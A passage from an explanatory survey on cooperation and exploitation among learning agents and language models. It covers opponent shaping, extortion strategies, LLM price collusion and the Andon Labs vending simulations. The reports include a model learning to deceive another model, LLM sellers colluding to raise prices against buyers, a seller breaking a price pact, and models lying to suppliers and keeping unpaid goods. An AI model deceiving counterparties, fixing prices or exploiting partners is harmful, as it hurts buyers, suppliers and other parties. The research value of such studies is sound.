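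There is also little sign that current models treat their own choices as evidence of what their partners will do. When Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that it should defect in *CoopEval*, it took its partner's probability of cooperating as fixed, which is the causal argument for defecting. An evidential agent would first have considered whether that probability was correlated with its own choice.

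## Do agents trained by trial and error discover cooperation?

A reinforcement learner needs no prior beliefs about its partner and no access to its partner's code, because it repeats the actions that earned more reward. The simplest way to train two such agents is to let each learn independently, treating the other as a fixed part of its environment. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way usually end up defecting against each other, even when δ is high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

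### Why independent learners slide into defection

Suppose B cooperates with probability p if A cooperated in the last round and with probability q if A defected. By the same calculation as for generous tit for tat, cooperating pays A only if

2δ(p − q) ≥ 1.

At δ = 0.9, p has to exceed q by at least 0.56. An untrained agent whose p and q are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 has about a 10% chance of reciprocating this strongly. In the other 90% of cases, A learns to defect. B then learns to defect too, because A defects whatever B does.

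A reciprocating partner may only delay this. If B reciprocates, A learns to cooperate all the time. B can then defect without being punished, so it gradually stops reciprocating, and once p − q falls below 0.56, A starts to defect too. A's learning rule ignores how A's behaviour affects what B learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that randomly initialised agents learned to defect with high probability when each adjusted its strategy in whatever direction raised its own expected payoff.

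### When simple learners cooperate anyway

Q-learning, one of the oldest reinforcement learning methods, has a more mixed record. A Q-learner keeps a table estimating the long-run value of each action in each situation. If it remembers one round, there are four situations, one for each combination of the two agents' last moves. After each move, it shifts its estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the sum of the payoff it received and δ times the best estimate for the new situation. It usually picks the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes explores by picking at random, which it does less often as training goes on.

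In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of Q-learners with people in the laboratory. A lone defector got 50, mutual defectors 25 each and a lone cooperator 12. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, was 32, 40 or 48. They ran 1,000 pairs of Q-learners in each condition and measured cooperation once the strategies had settled, which could take hundreds of millions of rounds. Each cell shows the algorithms' cooperation rate first, then people's.

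| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0%, 8% | 0%, 21% | 3%, 45% |
| 0.75 | 0%, 19% | 0.4%, 60% | 31%, 68% |
| 0.9 | 9%, 36% | 39%, 80% | 66%, 89% |
| 0.95 | 38%, 52% | 55%, 83% | 60%, 88% |

The running game corresponds almost exactly to R = 37.5, between the first two columns. The Q-learners mostly responded to incentives in the direction theory predicts, but they needed stronger incentives to cooperate than people did. With R = 40, cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.4 and risk dominant when δ is at least about 0.61. Yet at δ = 0.75, people cooperated 60% of the time and the algorithms almost never did.

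More exploration raised cooperation only where cooperation was already attractive. When Kasberger and colleagues increased the expected number of random trials of each table entry from 20 to 1,000, cooperation at δ = 0.95 rose from 55% to 85% with R = 40, but fell from 38% to about 8% with R = 32. Longer memory had no consistent effect. With R = 40 and δ = 0.95, agents that remembered two rounds cooperated in 97% of rounds when they explored a lot. When they explored less, remembering the second round lowered cooperation from 55% to 45%.

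Some of this cooperation doesn't rest on threats. With R = 48 and δ of 0.9 or more, the strategy Q-learners learned most often was what Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift lose-shift, which cooperates only after both agents have defected. Two agents that play it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and would average 1.5 points per round in the running game. It isn't an equilibrium, because a constant defector would alternate between 3 points and 1 against it and average 2. Kasberger and colleagues attribute the strategy to coincidence. Two agents that have been defecting sometimes start trying cooperation at about the same time, and the reward they both receive reinforces cooperation. Exploration can end before either has learned how much it would gain by defecting alone.

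Such coincidences require a stable partner. When Kasberger and colleagues instead moved the Q-learners between partners in groups of ten, as experimenters do with people, cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R at least 40. Win-shift lose-shift disappeared, and the agents that still cooperated mostly played grim. Training also took longer in these groups, which may explain part of the difference. (Q-learners can also learn to keep prices high in simulated markets.)

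### Extortion

An agent that knows its partner is learning can earn more than it would by reciprocating fairly. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that some strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which they called extortion, can hold a partner to a fixed, smaller share of the gains from cooperation while still making cooperation worthwhile for the partner.

Suppose A cooperates with probability 0.8 after B has cooperated and never after B has defected. If B always cooperates, A gets 2 points in 80% of rounds and 3 in the rest, an average of 2.2. B gets 2 points in 80% of rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 1.6. Compared with mutual defection, A gains 1.2 points and B gains 0.6.

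A gains exactly twice as much as B however often B cooperates. Let y be the share of rounds in which B cooperates, and let r be A's probability of cooperating after B has cooperated, here 0.8. In a long game, A cooperates in a share ry of rounds, so the average payoffs are

A: 1 + (2 − r)y

B: 1 + (2r − 1)y.

With r = 0.8, A's payoff is 1 + 1.2y and B's is 1 + 0.6y. B can raise its own payoff only by cooperating more, which raises A's payoff by twice as much. The table shows other values of r when B always cooperates.

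| r | A's payoff | B's payoff | A's gain relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit for tat) | 2 | 2 | equal |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 7 times |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | B gains nothing |

Harsher extortion gives B less reason to accept. When δ is below 1, B does best by cooperating only if 2δr ≥ 1, so with r = 0.8, δ must be at least 0.625.

Extortion also works only if the partner gives way. If B keeps defecting, both get 1, and A loses more from this than B does. Two agents that rigidly play the strategy with r = 0.8 also end up with 1 each, because each cooperates only 80% as often as the other did in the round before, so cooperation dies out. The strategy works best when the extortioner's behaviour is settled and its partner is still learning.

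### Taking the partner's learning into account

Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent will learn. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea to deep reinforcement learning with LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy a to raise its payoff V(a, b), taking its partner's strategy b as given. A LOLA agent adjusts a to raise V(a, b + Δb), where Δb is the step the partner is about to take to improve its own payoff. Because Δb depends on a, the LOLA agent can choose a partly to change that step.

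In the two payoff formulas above, raising r reduces A's score at a rate of y, so an ordinary learner in A's place lowers r. If B is also an ordinary learner, it raises y when 2r − 1 is positive and lowers it otherwise, so B learns to defect once r falls below 1/2.

LOLA adds a term that multiplies A's gain from an increase in y, which is 2 − r, by the effect of r on B's incentive to increase y, which is 2. It also multiplies by η, the size of the learning step that A expects B to take. The slope that A follows is then

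−y + 2η(2 − r).

When r and y are both 1/2, this equals −0.5 + 3η. If η is above 1/6, A becomes more reciprocal, even though this lowers its immediate payoff, because it will make B more likely to cooperate. If A expects B to learn more slowly, A still lowers r.

In the experiments, pairs of ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other, while pairs of LOLA agents learned something close to tit for tat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that this strategy surprised the researchers, who had not built it in. Foerster and colleagues also found that an agent paired with an ordinary learner earned more by switching to LOLA.

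When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner that doesn't try to shape its partner's learning. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, examined the obvious fix, in which a second-order agent assumes that its partner is a LOLA agent, a third-order agent assumes a second-order partner, and so on. This sequence doesn't always converge. In one simple game with large learning steps, the mismatch between what the agents assumed and what they did was about a thousand times greater at the sixth order than at the first. Willi and colleagues instead trained a pair of update rules directly, so that each was a correct response to the other.

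LOLA can push agents away from outcomes where ordinary learning would be stable. Earlier work had suggested that LOLA's false assumption about how the other agent learns caused this, but Willi and colleagues proved that consistent rules, which avoid that assumption, can do the same. Agents using their rules earned nearly the highest total payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but did not learn tit for tat.

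LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and needs to know or estimate the partner's strategy, payoffs and learning rule. Later methods such as M-FOS (2022) avoid modelling the partner's learning rule. They reward an agent for its total payoff over many of the partner's updates, so it can learn by trial and error how its behaviour changes what the partner learns.

### A learning rule that exploits learners and cooperates with copies

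*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that learns the rule by which an agent updates its strategy. The learned rule, called DUOS, takes as input only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. Lee, Wang and colleagues tested it with Axelrod's payoffs in series of 50 matches, each 20 rounds long, and each agent updated its strategy between matches.

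By the end of a series against an ordinary learner, the learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. At these rates, the learner earns less than two-thirds of a point per round, although always defecting would have guaranteed it 1. No fixed extortion strategy could achieve this result against a partner that knew its best reply. As a control, Lee and colleagues froze DUOS's strategy after the first match, and the learner then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS therefore got its result by changing its strategy as the learner changed.

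Paired with a copy of itself, DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over the whole series and 99.8% at the end. It also won the prisoner's dilemma tournament despite losing six of its eight match-ups, much as tit for tat won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring its partners.

The cooperation between copies is weaker evidence than it looks for cooperation among self-interested learners. Games against a copy had 40% of the weight in the initial training mixture, and in those games Lee and colleagues credited both agents with the average of their two payoffs. With that reward, cooperating is better whatever the partner does, so those games were no longer dilemmas. The rule still learned to treat copies and ordinary learners differently, which is notable because it could tell them apart only by their play. Rules from separate training runs also cooperated with each other.

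### How mutual extortion can end in cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got learners that each pursue only their own reward to cooperate, without giving them a model of how others learn. They subtracted 1 from each of the running game's payoffs and used episodes of 100 rounds. They considered this fixed length long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end.

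Weis and colleagues had each learning agent play half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each combination of the two players' last moves. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had. Some agents were trained with a standard algorithm called A2C. Others were trained with predictive policy improvement, in which a network learns to predict the whole sequence of actions and rewards, including the agent's own. This method is the practical counterpart of the self-predicting agents in Meulemans and colleagues' theory. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

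Weis and colleagues then took the process apart, using separate experiments for each stage:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to work out within an episode what kind of partner it had, and to move towards the best reply. The network's weights stayed the same during the episode, so this adaptation came entirely from the record of play.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion. It cooperated just enough to keep the adaptive agent cooperating and took the larger share. In the running game's points, it earned about 1.9 per round with predictive policy improvement and 2.25 with A2C.
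3. They paired two agents that had both learned to extort. Each now pushed the other towards cooperation within the episode, and further training made both more cooperative still.

In the last stage, two extortioners come to cooperate because they adapt, unlike the two rigid extortioners in the earlier example, which end up defecting. An extortioner with r = 0.8 gives its partner a reason to cooperate whenever δ is at least 0.625. When both agents extort, each has this reason, and agents that adapt will act on it.

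Two further experiments by Weis and colleagues support this account. In the first, they told each agent at the start of an episode which fixed strategy it faced, or that it faced another learner. In the second, they removed the fixed strategies, so the agents trained only against each other. Both experiments ended in mutual defection. An agent that already knows its partner's strategy doesn't have to learn to adapt during play, and an agent that doesn't adapt can't be extorted, so no pressure towards cooperation develops.

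A2C was less reliable than predictive policy improvement. In the third stage, A2C pairs at first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random seed. The adaptability that makes cooperation possible also makes an agent vulnerable to a partner that has stopped learning, as seen in the second stage. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since they adapt to their prompts and train on very varied data. The agents they tested were far smaller networks that could only choose between cooperating and defecting.

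### Language models as shapers and victims

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model can steer what another learns. They used two copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. One, an ordinary learner, saw the previous round and updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated its weights only after five episodes, to raise its total payoff over all five. Its training therefore rewarded it for changing what its partner learned during those episodes.

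Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, with 1 point each per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper averaged 3.96 and the learner 0.10. The shaper began by cooperating often, cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew most of its remaining cooperation. By then the learner was doing far worse than if it had always defected. It probably failed to switch to defection partly because an agent that rarely defects gets little evidence of what defecting would earn. Showing an ordinary learner a summary of past play did not alone produce this result.

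Shaping can also help the partner. In a stag hunt, 90% of pairs of ordinary learners settled on the worse equilibrium, and agents averaged 1.30 points each. With a shaper in the pair, both agents averaged 3.96. In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's payoffs so that it valued mutual cooperation most, and all runs ended in mutual cooperation. When they gave the shaper the sum of both agents' payoffs, the equilibrium shifted to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects, because an agent that values only the total has no reason to resist exploitation.

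These experiments always paired a shaper with an ordinary learner, so they don't show whether two shapers would cooperate, as Weis and colleagues' agents did. Each model also answered with a single word and had no chance to reason or negotiate. The immediate risk is to systems that keep training on records of their own encounters, because a partner could influence their later behaviour without access to the training process.

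### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that the habits language models have from earlier training don't keep them from learning to defect. They used ordinary reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models began with payoffs above those of mutual defection, then drifted towards defection. The same happened in two games about dividing items.

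One of these, Trust-and-Split, requires the players to communicate. In each round, two players divide some coins. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. Over many rounds, both do best if they report their hands honestly and let the player who values the coins more take them all. The agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning reported their hands honestly but still proposed to take all the coins for themselves.

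Such agents can also learn to deceive. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. The small model sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and the larger model agreed. Training against GPT-5 Nano led to similar exploitation in a single run.

Piche and colleagues then adapted a shaping method called Advantage Alignment, because LOLA's calculations grow too quickly with network size to be practical for language models. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turned out than the agent expected. Ordinary training reinforces actions with a high advantage for the agent itself. Advantage Alignment in effect builds reciprocity into the learning rule by adding a term that multiplies the partner's advantage from the action by the agent's own recent advantages. The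 term reinforces actions that help the partner if the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the partner if it has been doing badly.

The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen models with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | With a copy | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
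| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of rewards cooperated best but were also the easiest to exploit, and a greedy agent earned slightly more against them than they earned with each other. A greedy agent earned 30.0 against Advantage Alignment agents, well below the 41.6 from cooperating. In a population of only greedy and Advantage Alignment agents, the Advantage Alignment agents would earn more than the greedy ones once they made up about 10% of it. Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to maximise their own rewards against fixed Advantage Alignment agents, and the new agents learned to cooperate.

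The method doesn't always work. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, which partly explains why the average with a copy was only 41.6. When Piche and colleagues tried another model, Olmo 3, with the settings they had chosen for Qwen, all three runs broke down and produced garbled text. During training, though not afterwards, the method also needs the partner's advantages, and so its rewards. A developer has these when it trains copies against each other, but not when its agent learns from encounters with a competitor's agent.

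### Would an owner choose a cooperative learner?

A learner that cooperates with its copy might still be a poor choice for its owner if another learner would earn more against the same partner. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 draft by Clifton and Riché, treats the choice of learning algorithm as a game between the owners. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither owner would gain by submitting a different one. This is a stricter test than checking whether the agents' final strategies are in equilibrium, because an owner might gain by deploying an algorithm that leads the partner to learn something else.

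Clifton and Riché construct such an equilibrium for owners who have agreed on a measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of payoffs. Each algorithm learns the strategy that maximises this measure, and also learns how to punish. If its partner departs from the agreed algorithm, it punishes the partner for a limited period and then returns to cooperation. The proof requires that each agent can check whether the other is following the agreed algorithm. An agent that can't check has to infer this from its partner's moves, which is difficult because a cooperative learner also makes mistakes early on.

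Clifton and Riché's experiments used a statistical test to detect whether the other agent was using the cooperative learning algorithm. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma with 3 subtracted from each of the running example's payoffs and some noise added. Two cooperative learners reached full cooperation, while a cooperative learner facing an ordinary one detected the difference and switched to defection. The ordinary learner's owner would then have done better to submit the cooperative algorithm. But for the test, Clifton and Riché gave the agents each other's learning rates, which real competitors would rarely share.

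DUOS and the language model shapers make the owner's choice harder, because they score higher against ordinary learners than they would by cooperating. As long as many such learners are in use, an owner has a reason to deploy an exploiter. How well exploiters do against each other depends on how they were trained. Lee and colleagues ran tournaments that included versions of two shapers, M-FOS and SHAPER, trained mainly to exploit ordinary learners. These versions did poorly against copies of themselves in the game of chicken, where both players lose badly if neither yields. M-FOS cooperated almost fully with other M-FOS agents in the prisoner's dilemma once its training included them.

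### Beyond two players and two actions

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a strategy that remembers only the last round needs just five probabilities, so a learner can find tit for tat by adjusting them. In larger games, a learner must first discover which long sequences of moves count as cooperation, then how to make its own cooperation depend on its partner's.

Lee and colleagues ran into this problem in the Coin Game, where two players move around a grid and collect coins. Their rule for this game could only shrink ordinary learning steps, keep them at full size or reverse them. It ended up leaving them almost unchanged, so it behaved like an ordinary learner and did no detectable shaping. M-FOS and SHAPER both outscored it. Foerster and colleagues did get cooperation from LOLA agents in a grid game, even when each agent had to estimate the other's strategy from its moves. Trust-and-Split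 suggests that free-form language doesn't have to prevent reciprocity either, at least when both proposals are visible at the end of each round.

Adding players may be a greater obstacle than adding actions. In a group of ten with random partners, an agent meets any particular partner in about one round in nine. The agent gives up points to teach that partner to cooperate, while most of the benefit goes to the other eight. Shaping then becomes a public good, and as with punishment, each agent has an incentive to leave it to others. Cooperation fell steeply when Kasberger and colleagues moved Q-learners between partners, which is consistent with this, though those agents weren't trying to shape each other.

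Reputation could restore the link between an agent's behaviour and its own reward. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a method called COOPER in a donation game with ten learners. Each agent judged the others from its own encounters and from gossip. COOPER did significantly better than LOLA and another shaping method, and cooperation fell when the researchers removed either source of information. With gossip, a single partner no longer bears the whole burden of teaching an agent to cooperate.

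## When do pricing agents sustain collusion, and how easily does it break?

Competing sellers each earn more if they all keep prices high than if they all charge low prices, but each could earn still more by undercutting the rest. Price competition is therefore a social dilemma among the sellers, and buyers are better off if the sellers fail to cooperate.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested language models that set prices for four firms whose products cost 1 to make. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, which is the competitive outcome, each firm charges 1.33 and earns 0.08. Their joint profit is highest at the monopoly price of 2.05, where each earns 0.20. But if one firm cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and the others' profits fall to 0.08 each. If all four move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, together they gain 0.48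 per round and buyers lose 0.66.

The grim trigger formula applies here too. A firm's most profitable cut from the monopoly price is to about 1.60, and the threat of permanent competition deters it if δ is at least 0.56. Several of the studies below use a version of this market with two firms, where the threshold is 0.39.

High prices are an equilibrium only if sellers punish undercutting, so high prices alone don't show that the sellers have solved the dilemma. When the sellers are software, researchers can test for this punishment directly. They stop the sellers from learning, force one to cut its price for a single round, and then let both follow their learned strategies again. If the seller that cut its price ends up with less profit than in an identical run without the cut, the punishment was strong enough to deter that cut.

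### Faster learners, but few effective punishments

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that pairs of Q-learners could learn to keep prices high in the two-firm market. When one was forced to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The learners needed about a million rounds, which is 114 years if prices change every hour. Frick (2026) explains why they were so slow in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*. Each firm had 15 possible prices, so a learner had to fill in a table of 3,375 values and visit each entry many times. It also couldn't learn to collude while its rival was exploring, because a rival that sets prices at random doesn't punish price cuts.

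Frick used a newer method, soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates how profitable each price will be and another chooses prices. What the first network learns about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices. After 50,000 rounds, or just under six years of hourly prices, 100 pairs of these learners had gained on average about 30% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits.

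Frick then forced each seller in turn to make the most profitable one-round price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests. In those cases, the rival typically punished for one round, and both sellers then raised their prices step by step. Most of these punishments also deterred a five-round cut. With three sellers, the one-round cut was unprofitable in 30% of tests.

Taken alone, even the 36% overstates the evidence for collusion. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of cuts were unprofitable. The test is informative only when prices are high, because sellers that are already competing have almost nothing to gain from a cut and can pass without having learned to punish.

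### Collusion or a failure to learn?

In the remaining cases, prices were above the competitive level even though undercutting would have paid. Critics of this research argue that such sellers have failed to learn to compete, rather than learned to collude. One of Frick's side experiments supports this view. In it, sellers using PPO, another popular learning method, gained more than 80% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits within about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices unconditionally.

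Frick points out that the profitable cuts usually gained only hundredths of a percent over 100 rounds, which makes the sellers look close to an equilibrium. But a one-round cut would gain little even if the rival never responded. At the average profit in these runs, two identical sellers would each charge about 1.56, and the best cut from that price would raise a seller's profit by about 1% in that round, or a hundredth of a percent over 100 rounds. A learner still experimenting with its own prices could easily overlook so small a gain, so these results fit a failure to learn at least as well as they fit collusion.

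Buyers pay the same high price under either explanation, but how long it lasts differs, because a price that nobody defends will fall once one seller discovers undercutting or its owner buys better software. Arnoud den Boer and colleagues similarly argued in 2022 that owners would not keep using Q-learners that a rival's algorithm could exploit.

Collusion also depends heavily on the algorithm and the market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't include a method called UCB. When both sellers used UCB, prices stayed near the maximum.

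For evidence from outside the laboratory, Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. Average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors had adopted pricing algorithms, but didn't change significantly when only one station had. This suggests that the algorithms softened competition, though we can't tell from margins whether they did it by punishing price cuts.

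### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without first being trained in the market. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 sellers play 300 rounds of the two-firm market, an experiment that *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes and partly repeats. The sellers couldn't communicate, but they saw the last 100 rounds and could leave notes for themselves. Two prompts told them to maximise long-run profit. The first added that they should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the second that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs per prompt, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, and the first brought profits close to the monopoly level.

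Fish and colleagues also rewound finished runs and replaced a seller's notes with worries about a price war. The seller then charged more, which is good evidence that fear of retaliation helped to keep prices up. Actual retaliation was mild, however. Under the first prompt, a seller's price moved by only about 10% of its rival's previous change, and under the second by about 2%. If a seller responded this weakly to a deliberate cut from the monopoly price, the response would cost the undercutter only about a third of what the cut had gained. GPT-4 may therefore have been avoiding a price war that would never have come. (The 10% is an average over ordinary price changes, and the response to a large cut could be harsher.)

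Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how far these results depend on the sellers being alike. They built the agents on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, set each seller's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit, and varied how much of its competitors' price history it could see.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
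| Two patient | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more price data, one with less | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Differences in patience and information lowered prices, as the theory predicts. Grim works only if every seller is patient enough, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't reliably punish a cut. Differences in model size had little effect on prices, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

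Some of the remaining price increase may not be collusion. A short-sighted seller's best price rises when its rival charges more. In the two-firm market that Frick used, the competitive price is 1.47, but the best one-round reply to a rival charging the monopoly price of 1.93 is 1.66. One seller that keeps its price high can therefore raise both prices without any punishment. The high figure for three sellers may also partly reflect a lower competitive price, since that price usually falls as sellers join, making the same price a larger percentage increase.

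### When the sellers run on different models

Lee's four-firm market used the cheapest models from four providers, with reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. Each of 11 combinations played 20 runs of 200 rounds without communicating. The table covers the last 50 rounds for eight of these combinations. The second column shows how much of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits the sellers gained.

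| Sellers | Share of possible gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

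GPT's prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which left both sellers and buyers worse off. Its negative figure therefore isn't evidence of competition.

Mixing models had no significant effect on average. According to Lee, the outcome depends on which models are present. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stayed where they stopped. Gemini started highest, so markets that included it tended to settle higher. This account is plausible, but the effects of mixing in the individual two-model markets were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. There is stronger evidence that a market with one of each model colludes less than the average market of identical models.

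Once prices had settled, sellers rarely punished undercutting. After round 30, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its price in the next round 22% of the time, and Claude did so 18% of the time. In the markets with Gemini and DeepSeek, DeepSeek charged less than Gemini (1.79 against 1.85) and earned more. Four of the all-Gemini runs stayed at the opening price of 3.00, where each seller earned about 0.03. Any one seller could have earned about 0.54 in the next round by cutting its price to 1.80. In their notes, the sellers nevertheless called the 3.00 price a stable equilibrium from which nobody had a reason to deviate.

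Many of these markets would therefore probably not count as collusion under the forced-deviation test. They would also be vulnerable to a more responsive competitor. Bichler and colleagues matched a language model that kept prices high against a learning algorithm called coin betting, which could see the model's prices. The algorithm priced one or two steps below the model and earned 71% of their combined profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the model stopped keeping its price high and both prices fell.

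Bichler and colleagues also found that the same kind of model can collude or compete depending on what its owner shows it. Sellers that saw every past price, including their rival's, and set a new price each round kept prices high even when the cheaper seller took every customer. Sellers that saw a summary of past results and updated a mix of prices every 25 rounds moved to nearly competitive prices. When the researchers tested each change separately, hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most, and asking for a mix of prices instead of a single one made little difference. Each test had only five runs and the results varied widely, but they are consistent with the theory of monitoring.

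### What it costs to prevent collusion

Garra tested three ways of lowering prices in the two-firm market, using DeepSeek-V3.1. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second reduced each seller's profit by the expected damages, which were calculated from the chance of detection and the seller's accumulated overcharging. The sellers saw only the reduced profit. The third added a seller that charged random prices around the competitive level. In the table, 0% is the competitive price and 100% is the monopoly price.

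| Measure | Profit-protecting prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | −17% |
| Warning | 24% | −4% |
| Expected damages | 8% | −9% |
| Random third seller | −37% | −57% |

Each combination had only seven runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The warning takes little effort, but six of the seven runs with the first prompt still ended above the competitive price. To set damages, a regulator has to know the competitive and monopoly prices, which are hard to estimate in a real market. Adding the third seller lowered prices most, partly because any additional seller creates competition, but in a real market someone would have to pay for a business that sets its prices at random.

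Switching from the first ordinary prompt to the second lowered prices more than either the warning or the damages did. Owners have no incentive to switch, since the first prompt earns them more. A regulator relying on prompts would have to inspect them, and Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that it would also have to inspect the information sellers receive.

For learning algorithms, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose removing the ability to retaliate. Their method, CURB, penalizes a learner in proportion to how much its behavior after a rival defects differs from its behavior after the rival cooperates. They prove for two players that a large enough penalty rules out equilibria that rely on punishment. Two sellers could still settle on charging the monopoly price unconditionally, so the method also trains each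 learner on invented experiences in which it undercuts its rival without retaliation. Using both parts cut two Q-learners' share of the possible gain from 88% to almost zero, while the penalty alone reduced it only partly.

This works only if sellers accept, or can be forced to accept, a learning rule that lowers their profits. A designer also has to define which price changes count as defection. The penalty does little about high prices that don't depend on retaliation, which may include those in most of Frick's runs and many of Lee's. A more basic problem is that the same penalty would remove tit for tat and grim from the running game, leaving an agent unable to collude with competitors but also unable to protect itself in a useful partnership. Sivachandran and Paleja suggest defining defection so that the penalty targets only coordination that harms outsiders, which requires the designer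 to know in advance where the harm will occur.

### Price floors in a simulated vending business

The sellers in these experiments could communicate only through their prices. In simulations by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, language models run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email each other. They can agree on prices explicitly, but the agreements are not binding.

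In July 2026 the competitors were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. According to the Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), all three were buying drinks for $1.50 when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulation's "management" and asked for a fine or disqualification. Management acknowledged each report and said it might or might not act, but never did.

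Each seller had a strong incentive to undercut the others. If three sellers share the customers equally at $2.15, each makes 65 cents on a third of the drinks. A seller that attracts everyone by charging $2.14 makes 64 cents on all of them, almost three times as much. If undercutting led to competition that eliminated profits permanently, a δ of 2/3 would still be enough to deter it, and with daily prices over a year, future profits carry far more weight than that. But the year had a known end, and the same report describes the goal as earning more than the other models. An agent that cares only about finishing ahead gains nothing when everyone's profit rises equally.

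Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) states that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. But Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 once recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed similar schemes.

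In September, Andon Labs ran four games between the three newer models named in the title of its write-up, and none of the models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. All three models lied to suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, so general honesty doesn't explain the lack of collusion.

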